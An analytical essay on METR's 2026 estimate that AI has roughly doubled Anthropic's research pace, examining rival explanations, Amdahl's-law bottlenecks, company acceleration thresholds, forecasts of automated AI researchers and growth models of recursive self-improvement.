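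A third said that researchers first used Claude to complete lines of code and write small scripts, then supervised one copy as it built a whole feature, and now direct many agents at once. This year Anthropic has offered staff rewards for giving agents ideas that would otherwise have seemed too far-fetched to try, and some researchers have handed over ten ideas at a time to see which worked. Testing ideas this way reduces the need for research taste, at least on experiments cheap enough to run in bulk.

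But people stayed in charge of the research. Researchers told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting them, and that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. They also reported "signs of life" in this area, which METR takes to mean that such contributions could come soon. If METR is right about the cause, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without first replacing human judgement.

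### Why a 12-fold uplift can mean a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains for themselves than METR found for the company. In informal polls and surveys in spring 2025, they estimated that AI made them 1.3 to 1.4 times as productive. The estimate rose to about 5 times in June 2026 with Mythos 5, and to about 12 times in October with Model 4.

Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity differs from the company's pace. The figures also rose about ninefold in a year and a half, while measured progress roughly doubled. Either the staff exaggerate or most of their extra output does not lead to better models.

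The researcher who gets experiments running in 80% less time shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose this stage used to take half of each project, with the other half spent waiting for results, interpreting them and deciding what to do next. A ten-week project would now take six weeks, since the five weeks of setup shrink to one. The researcher is five times as fast at setting up experiments, but finishes projects only 1.7 times as fast.

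Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate uplift using the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. He assumed that a line of code today is worth as much as a line written before 2025, then applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and his assumption about the code is doubtful, since Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise overstates the gain in productivity. But even an uplift well above two would be consistent with METR's result, because researchers who produce more still have to share a limited supply of computing power.

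### What an 80% share implies

Suppose Anthropic now improves its models at 1.9 times the old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The increase is 0.9, of which AI contributes 0.72 and other causes 0.18. Without the additional help from AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one. AI therefore multiplies the pace by:

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

About 11 of the 14 extra AECI points a year would come from AI and about 3 from everything else. A quantity that tripled each year at the old pace would now grow about eightfold a year. It would grow 3.7-fold if the company had all its other advantages but no more help from AI than before.

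The result changes a great deal within the range that METR considers plausible:

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace without the additional AI help, at an 80% share | Factor due to AI, at an 80% share | Factor due to AI, at a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.8 | 1.36 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

With an 80% share, AI alone would double the pace only if the overall acceleration reached about 2.7, which is near the top of METR's confidence interval. With a 50% share, AI alone would not double the pace anywhere in the table.

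These factors leave out the help that AI gave before October 2025, because that help is already part of the old pace. If it had made progress 10% faster, AI would now make progress almost 1.8 times as fast (1.6 × 1.1) as it would be with no AI. Whether AI has doubled the speed of research can therefore depend on whether the comparison is with last year or with a laboratory that uses no AI.

### Reasoning models as a rival explanation

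Progress in AI had sped up once before, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete half the time), a combined mathematics index, and an index from the WeirdML coding test. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, then compared how well the curves predicted scores from the six months after the data they were fitted to.

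Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. The data fit best with one trend line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

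WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. But WeirdML's data covered only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check the answers, so they share the main weakness of the AECI.

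nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, uses this history to challenge METR's explanation. In the public index, the acceleration of 2024 was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change much that year. It roughly doubled in late 2025, and has been steady since. The leading score in the industry therefore did not double its pace twice. Each company had one speed-up of about the same size, and the later one may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving at Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI.

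This is a serious objection, because Anthropic could have had such a speed-up without any growth in AI's research ability. The objection is also compatible with METR's finding on training compute. If a company moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, where it brings larger gains, its models can improve faster even though its total compute grows more slowly. METR saw how Anthropic divided its training compute, so it could have checked for this, but readers can't check it themselves.

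METR accepts part of the objection when it says that other causes played a large role in late 2025. But if the overall pace has stayed the same, its account implies that those causes have since faded. If AI supplied half of the 14 extra points a year in late 2025 and 80% of them a year later, its contribution would have risen from 7 points to about 11, and the contribution of everything else would have fallen from 7 to about 3. That could happen if the gains from reinforcement learning were running out just as AI became more useful, but it would be something of a coincidence. If the pace has risen further during the year, as some of METR's evidence suggests, the other causes need not have faded so much.

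OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents greatly speed up research, OpenAI's progress should have accelerated a second time by now. nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration in the public scores. The data are sparse, and OpenAI may have stronger models it hasn't released, but for now the lack of a second acceleration counts against the view that AI is the main cause of the speedup.

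The two explanations also make different predictions. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. If AI's research work is the main cause, the fast pace should continue and probably increase as the models improve. Model 4's score suggests that Anthropic had not slowed down by October 2026, but the forecast runs to the end of 2027.

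### How unreleased models change the picture

People disagree about the pace partly because they look at different models. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Thezvi thinks these internal models rule out a single jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change, though someone who looked only at public models could argue for that.

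Model 4 scored 178.6, while the best public model in METR's data, Opus 5.5, scored 174.5. At 29 points a year, the 4.1-point gap is about seven weeks of progress. A constant seven-week delay would move every point on the chart by the same amount, so it would not make public progress look slower. Public data understate the pace if the delay is growing, or if too few models have come out since the break to show a clear trend.

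Unreleased models can explain the difference between 1.7 and 1.9, but they are not needed to explain why Anthropic sped up while the industry's leading score rose steadily. According to nostalgebraist, the public index already shows Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic sped up while it was behind OpenAI, so its faster progress did not raise the leading score at first. Some of that progress may also have been easier because OpenAI had already shown that training models to reason worked well. Now that Anthropic has caught up, this advantage should shrink.

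### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than METR's. Its August risk report said AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) specifies that the comparison was with research without AI, so the claim was about AI's contribution rather than the total change in pace.

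The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and thought a public figure of roughly 2 would have been more informative.

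The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which 新智元 describes as two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR (2026) had also criticised the previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

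Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If the threshold refers to the total pace of progress, METR's estimate of a speedup by a factor of about 2 supports her. If AI has to cause the whole doubling, Anthropic could still be below the threshold, because AI's contribution, by the arithmetic above, is a factor of about 1.6, or almost 1.8 compared with using no AI. METR's estimate is uncertain enough to allow either result.

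Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it is hard to determine by how much. In his defence of the redactions, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

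The argument is reasonable for details of training methods but weaker for broad figures, such as how much of the acceleration came from each of AI, staff and computing power. Those figures would help the public judge the risk without telling a competitor much about how to build a model. Anthropic also had a financial interest in how the findings looked, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Its prospectus now includes a warning that future models may soon cross the acceleration threshold, according to 新智元.

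McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands in relation to its safety policy. Even a rough account of how Anthropic's training compute shifted towards reinforcement learning after October 2025 would help readers judge between METR's explanation and nostalgebraist's.

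## How small the human share must become

If METR is right, Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace while people still choose what to work on. How much faster a laboratory could go with people still making that choice depends on how long their part of the work takes.

### The speed limit set by human work

Take a research project that used to last 100 days. Agents take over work that filled 80 of those days and do it ten times as fast, so it now takes 8. People still need 20 days for the rest. The project lasts 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. In general, if agents speed up a share f of the original time by a factor s:

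speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time.

| Share of time AI speeds up (f) | Factor (s) | Speed-up | Speed-up if AI took no time | People's share of the shorter project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 3.6 | 5 | 71% |
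| 95% | 10 | 6.9 | 20 | 34% |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

In the first row, making the agents another hundred times faster would raise the speed-up only from 3.6 to just under 5. Giving them 15 more of the original 100 days of work, without making them any faster, would raise it to 6.9. To go ten times as fast, a laboratory has to cut the human part to less than a tenth of the original time, however fast its agents are.

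In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026, Todd guessed that Claude Opus 4.6 let researchers automate less than half of their work. He reasoned that this should make them less than twice as productive.

The share f refers to time under the old way of working, so laboratories don't measure it when they count code or tasks. Agents can also help with work that they can't take over. If they did a quarter of a project instantly and didn't help with the rest, the project would go 1.3 times as fast. If they also helped people do the other three quarters in half the time, it would go 2.7 times as fast. At Anthropic, where Claude "leads" about a quarter of the work and collaborates on most of the rest, the collaboration could matter more than the work Claude leads.

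Even a complete list of tasks may leave out some of the time people spend. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, responding to Anthropic's index, predicts that people will be able to hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, but will keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. AI could do 100% of the listed tasks while people still slowed the process. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code, yet teams release products only moderately faster. This is a good reason not to read 100% on an index as full automation, but it doesn't show that the work between tasks will stay human. Agents already do some of it, as when A-Evolve-Training detected that its own metric had become misleading.

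### When the mix of work changes

The formula holds only if people move to the work that remains. Suppose a team of ten spends 80% of its time on engineering and 20% on choosing and interpreting experiments. If agents take over the engineering and all ten people can do the remaining work, the team will get through five times as many projects. But if eight of them are engineers and two are scientists who were already fully occupied, the engineers' free time adds nothing until they learn the scientists' job. Most teams are somewhere between these two cases.

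A laboratory can also choose projects that need less judgement. It might be possible to get the same result as the 100-day project with 195 days of engineering and only 5 of judgement. Nobody would have chosen this approach before, because it took twice as long. With agents that do engineering ten times as fast, it takes 24.5 days, less than the 28 days of the original plan. With instant engineering it takes 5 days, and the limit on the speed-up rises from 5 to 20. Todd allows for this when he exempts projects that can use huge amounts of basic engineering from his estimate. A fixed f therefore understates what AI can do where extra engineering can replace judgement.

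It overstates the gain where the agents' work is worse than the human work it replaces. Suppose that, in the original project, people check the agents' work in a tenth of the time they once needed to do it, and must redo a fifth of it themselves. The agents take 8 days, the checking 8, the repeated work 16 and the human part 20. The project now lasts 52 days, and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 1.9. If people had to redo half the work, the speed-up would be 1.3.

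### Weak links

The formula also treats the parts of a project as a sequence, but a laboratory runs many projects at once, and people can interpret one experiment while agents set up the next. The slowest stage then limits the output, as on a production line. Suppose engineers could set up 50 experiments a week and scientists could interpret 60. If agents could set up 500, the laboratory would complete 60 experiments a week instead of 50, a speed-up of 1.2.

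Economists describe such cases with a more general formula:

speed-up = ((1 − f) + f × s^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The new number, ρ, describes how well extra work of one kind makes up for a shortage of another. At ρ = −1 this is Amdahl's law. At ρ = 1, AI's work can replace human work completely, and the more negative ρ becomes, the more the scarcest kind of work holds up everything else. Here are the three earlier cases with different values:

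| How the two kinds of work combine | f = 80%, s = 10 | f = 95%, s = 10 | f = 99%, s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scarcer one sets the pace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong bottleneck (ρ = −3) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Amdahl's law (ρ = −1) | 3.6 | 6.9 | 50 |
| Weak bottleneck (ρ close to 0) | 6.3 | 8.9 | 95 |
| Full replacement (ρ = 1) | 8.2 | 9.6 | 99 |

The same degree of automation can make research 50 times as fast or less than five times as fast, depending on ρ. With a strong bottleneck, the human share must fall to 0.1% before even instant AI could make research ten times as fast, compared with 10% under Amdahl's law.

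Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, names the same three determinants for any research field: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The laboratories' figures mostly concern the first two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that human labour becomes a bottleneck if agents can help with only some parts of research, for instance because they lack taste. Giving the agents more computing power then has diminishing returns.

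According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and observed none that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even taken at face value, the finding is little evidence about a much larger speed-up. If one day of work in every ten requires a person, that day hardly delays anyone while the rest still takes nine days. The delay becomes obvious only after agents have shortened those nine days.

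### Research taste as fewer wasted experiments

In thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger reports that many people in the current debate regard research taste as the main limiting factor. Its value is easy to calculate in a simple model. Let p be the chance that an idea works, given that somebody chose to test it. On average, a laboratory needs 1/p experiments to find an idea that works. If each experiment takes c days to code and e days to run, the time per success is:

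(c + e) / p

Suppose people take four days to code an idea, agents code it in negligible time, and running it takes one day. One in ten of the ideas that people choose works, compared with one in 40 of those that agents choose.

| Who chooses | Who codes | Days per experiment | Experiments per success | Days per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| People | Agents | 1 | 10 | 10 |
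| Agents | Agents | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Research becomes five times as fast when AI does the coding. If AI also chooses the ideas, most of that gain is lost, because the laboratory runs four times as many experiments for each success. Automating the coding does not reduce this fourfold human advantage in choosing ideas.

People also take time to choose. If they spend h days thinking about each idea, and their ideas are t times as likely to work as the agents' ideas, human choice is faster as long as:

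h < (t − 1) × e

With t = 4, it is worth spending up to three days choosing a one-day experiment. For a five-minute experiment, like those in Karpathy's autoresearch project, the limit is 15 minutes, so it makes sense to let the agent try nearly everything. If agents improve until t is 1.2, the limit falls to about five hours for the one-day experiment and one minute for the five-minute one. Once agents choose as well as people do, time people spend choosing only slows the work.

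This model runs experiments one at a time. A laboratory with spare chips could run all 40 at once and find its success just as quickly, making up for the agents' weaker taste with more computing power. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who makes a case for this approach by comparing AI research to mathematics, where models have recently solved famous problems partly through "incredible persistence". The essay also cites the technology writer Ramez Naam, who argues that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

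Patel's comparison fits best when experiments use few resources. In mathematics, a failed attempt uses little more than the agent's own running time, but a failed training experiment also uses chips that other experiments need. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that agents would increase each frontier laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands. A hundred times as many agents could propose a hundred times as many ideas, but the laboratory couldn't test them all without a similar increase in experiment compute.

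Persistence also fails if the agents never propose the right kind of idea, because if p is zero for some class of ideas, 40 attempts are no better than ten. Persistence is least practical in the largest training runs. A laboratory that can afford one such run every few months can't afford three failures for each success, and small tests may not reveal an idea whose benefit grows with scale. Even a small human advantage would be valuable in choosing these large runs, while people could hand over the choice of small experiments much earlier.

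### The thresholds that companies use

OpenAI and Anthropic have each defined levels of research automation that call for stronger safeguards, but none of the definitions specifies what share of the work humans would still do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that a similar advance took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra is at "High", which a model can reach while people make every important decision.

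*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the Anthropic policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, caused the doubling.

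The first condition concerns the total pace, which METR estimates at 1.9 times the old pace. A faster baseline would lower that ratio. But the condition uses the word "expect", so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a full doubling. This favours Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

The two companies' numbers can be compared by converting both into a human share, but the conversion needs an extra step because research staff are only one input to progress. Todd estimated in the spring that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2. If the pace of progress rises as a constant power of productivity, that power is about 0.39 (1.6^0.39 ≈ 1.2). The table applies this power to the two companies' thresholds and to AI's current contribution at Anthropic, which is a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2) if the pace has doubled and AI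 accounts for 80% of the increase. The last column uses Amdahl's law and assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly.

| Level | Pace of progress | Productivity needed | Most of the original time people could still take |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's current contribution at Anthropic | 1.7 | 4 | 25% |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 6 | 17% |
| OpenAI's "Critical", measured by pace | 5 | 63 | 1.6% |

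At Anthropic's threshold, people could still be doing a sixth of the original work, enough for them to choose every research direction, but at OpenAI's "Critical" threshold they would have time for little beyond setting goals and approving the results.

These shares are rough, and the last is the least certain because it is extrapolated a long way from a small speed-up. With an exponent of 0.6, it would be 7%. If computing power became a strong bottleneck, no increase in productivity would make progress five times as fast.

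Cunningham and colleagues suggest calling research "automatable" when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. This definition doesn't depend on pace. A laboratory could reach that point and still employ people, because of regulation or because companies are slow to change how they work.

### When forecasters expect full automation

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecast five days after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They consider this milestone reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

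That definition compares AI alone with people alone. It leaves open whether people working with AI would do better than AI alone, so a company could reach the milestone and still keep a few researchers because their taste improved the results. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached their dates in several ways, each with its own assumption about human judgement:

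| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate research taste | Taste keeps improving at the recent rate, with no extra boost from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate uplift reported by staff | Growing help with research eventually covers judgement too | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's automation levels | Work keeps moving up the levels as it has so far | Late 2027 |
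| Extrapolate uplift per point on the ECI | Each point of capability brings a larger gain than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, limited to cases that match METR's estimate | In the median case, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date needs the most caution. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration as large as the one METR now reports had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the model. The forecasters kept the few simulated histories that matched it and looked at what happened next. This calculation is reasonable if the model is sound and events took an unlikely course, but so poor a prediction is also evidence that the model is wrong, and the forecasters could not settle on an explanation for the miss. When they also required the histories to match a smaller acceleration in May,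 the date moved later.

Extrapolating from automation levels has a different weakness. Anthropic's index has risen quickly at the level where Claude leads under supervision, but none of the work has reached full autonomy. The curve can show how fast people are handing over work that they still supervise. Anyone who uses it to forecast unsupervised research has to assume that the step to full autonomy will follow a similar path.

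AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030 before METR's report and is now 2027. Much of this latest change depends on one assessment of one company, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the published version "is missing too much". Thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

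Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also concludes that full automation is nearer than he had thought. He says the speed-up might come from more help with coding than he expected, from better performance at research itself, or from something else. The source matters for forecasts because better research judgement raises the limit set by a laboratory's human work, whereas more help with coding mainly makes agents faster at work they already do, which brings the laboratory closer to that limit.

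In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the forecasts by comparing them with data on how OpenAI's staff use agents. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's benchmark had predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks with automatic scores, while real research is messy. The slower growth is strong evidence against treating a benchmark's time horizon as the length of project an agent can manage alone. It is weaker evidence against a fast speed-up, because agents that need frequent correction can still save researchers a great deal of time.

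Todd's forecast predates both METR's report and Naam's figures. Anthropic's capability index showed the model Mythos making about six months of progress in two, but Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was a more likely cause than AI's help with research. He expected something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) and an intelligence explosion in three to four years if existing trends continued, and in one to two if progress accelerated. One argument for the faster case, which he attributes to many people, is that AI that learns to plan and correct itself over several weeks should soon be able to do so over several months. A commenter objected that a junior programmer who handles multi-week tasks well isn't necessarily ready to guide a project lasting years. If the same is true of AI, learning to do longer tasks won't by itself give it the judgement to run a research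 programme.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (quoted in akiranin, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*). He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor by itself. This is a stricter milestone than the superhuman researcher, because the system must be able to do without any advantage in judgement that humans still have. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it has not published a probability of reaching that goal. To reach it, OpenAI's agents would have to take on much of the judgement that its "research intern" still leaves to people.

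## Whether the gains would compound

Handing research to AI could speed it up once or repeatedly. Suppose agents double what every researcher at a laboratory gets done. The laboratory will keep getting faster only if the better models it produces speed up the work again, by enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find.

Some recent gains can happen only once. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, for example, it can grow at most another tenfold. The extra agents may make research faster, but OpenAI can't keep speeding it up by raising their share of compute this much.

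### The growth model

Economists often use a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of software, which doubles when a model needs half as much computation for the same performance. Let R be the research input, which for now means the number of researchers. Then:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same team makes progress half as fast once A has quadrupled.

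In this model, a one-off increase in research effort speeds up growth only temporarily. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and a laboratory doubles its research staff and then stops hiring, the growth rate of A jumps by about 52% (a factor of 2^0.6), then falls as the easier improvements run out. It is back at its old level once A has risen by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The exponent 1.2 is λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, or r. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

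Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. (This assumes that models become cheaper to run as fast as they become cheaper to train.) The formula becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

The constant k now also includes the number of chips. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows, and if r is exactly 1, it continues at a steady rate.

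Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (six, then 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and any number of doublings would fit into the first eight months. Real progress would hit a physical limit before then, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

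Software progress could be fast for a while even if it eventually slowed. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in under a year.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A simple model of research input is labour^a × compute^(1−a), where a is labour's share. If experiment compute stays fixed while AI labour grows with A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(aλ − β), so growth accelerates only if r × a is above 1.

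With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, the value of a decides the outcome:

| Labour's share (a) | r × a | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | Up 7% | Twice the starting rate |
| 0.83 | 1.0 | None | The starting rate |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Down 13% | A quarter of the starting rate |

These values of λ and β are only illustrative, but they show that an estimate of r above 1 can still be too low for an intelligence explosion. According to Cunningham and colleagues, if a laboratory spends its money well, a equals labour's share of its research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a were a third, r would have to be above 3.

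### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input, so researchers can estimate it from the past. Eth and Davidson collected these figures, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logical formulas) | 3.5 |
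| Linear programming (allocating limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, because the data leave out post-training and new capabilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of hardware. This range already accounts for limited experiment compute, so it should be compared with 1 directly, without multiplying by a again. Both adjustments are judgements, and the result could be above or below 1.

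Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer estimates of r, from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed the research, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The team includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues use a lower r of about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

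Many of these estimates are weak because they count researchers but not the computing power they used. If labour's share is 0.5 and experiment compute grew twice as fast as staff, attributing all the progress to researchers would give an r of 1.4 when the true value was 0.93. With compute fixed, r × a would then be 0.47, less than half the value needed for an explosion.

### Whether labour can replace compute

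The formula with a fixed share a describes a middle case. Fixed compute would matter less if researchers could easily make up for a lack of chips by thinking harder, and more if every advance required a certain number of large experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how far a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes.

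Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies once AI can replace human researchers and compute stays fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Condition for accelerating growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (labour can replace compute) | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × a above 1 |
| Below 1 (each needs the other) | β below 0, so that improvements get easier to find |

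When σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits how far extra AI labour can raise research input. Growth could then accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could have produced an explosion by itself.

Growth could still accelerate for a while before research reached the ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the length of this period depends on how strongly research needs both inputs, and that it knew of no good estimate.

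Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in research compute per employee with changes in the price of compute relative to wages. The result was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

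A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold change in relative price has changed the ratio of compute to researchers by a factor of 10^2, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest training runs also use 100 times as much compute as before. An experiment near that scale costs ten times as much relative to a researcher, but the company still runs the same number per researcher, so σ is 0 when measured with these experiments instead of total compute.

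Which of these answers is right depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Eth and Davidson doubt that they must, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They add that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more of them on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that the largest models benefit from the same software. If a laboratory uses it to train a better model with the same compute as before, an experiment at that scale still needs as much compute as it did before.

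The data can't show whether the gains would compound. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their near-zero estimate badly wrong. Their higher estimate is also uncertain, because it falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently, which is too close to 1 to tell whether the true value is above or below the threshold.

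### If people keep some of the tasks

This section has so far assumed that AI does all the research labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when a fixed number of people still do the tasks that AI cannot. In its model, better technology lets AI do more research per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

Amdahl's law shows roughly how fast that share must fall. If AI does its tasks instantly, the speed of research is one divided by the human share. With r = 1.2 and no shortage of experiment compute, growth accelerates only if each doubling of A cuts the human share by at least 44%. In a laboratory where people did 20% of the original work, their share would have to fall to about 11% after one doubling, 6% after two and 3.5% after three.

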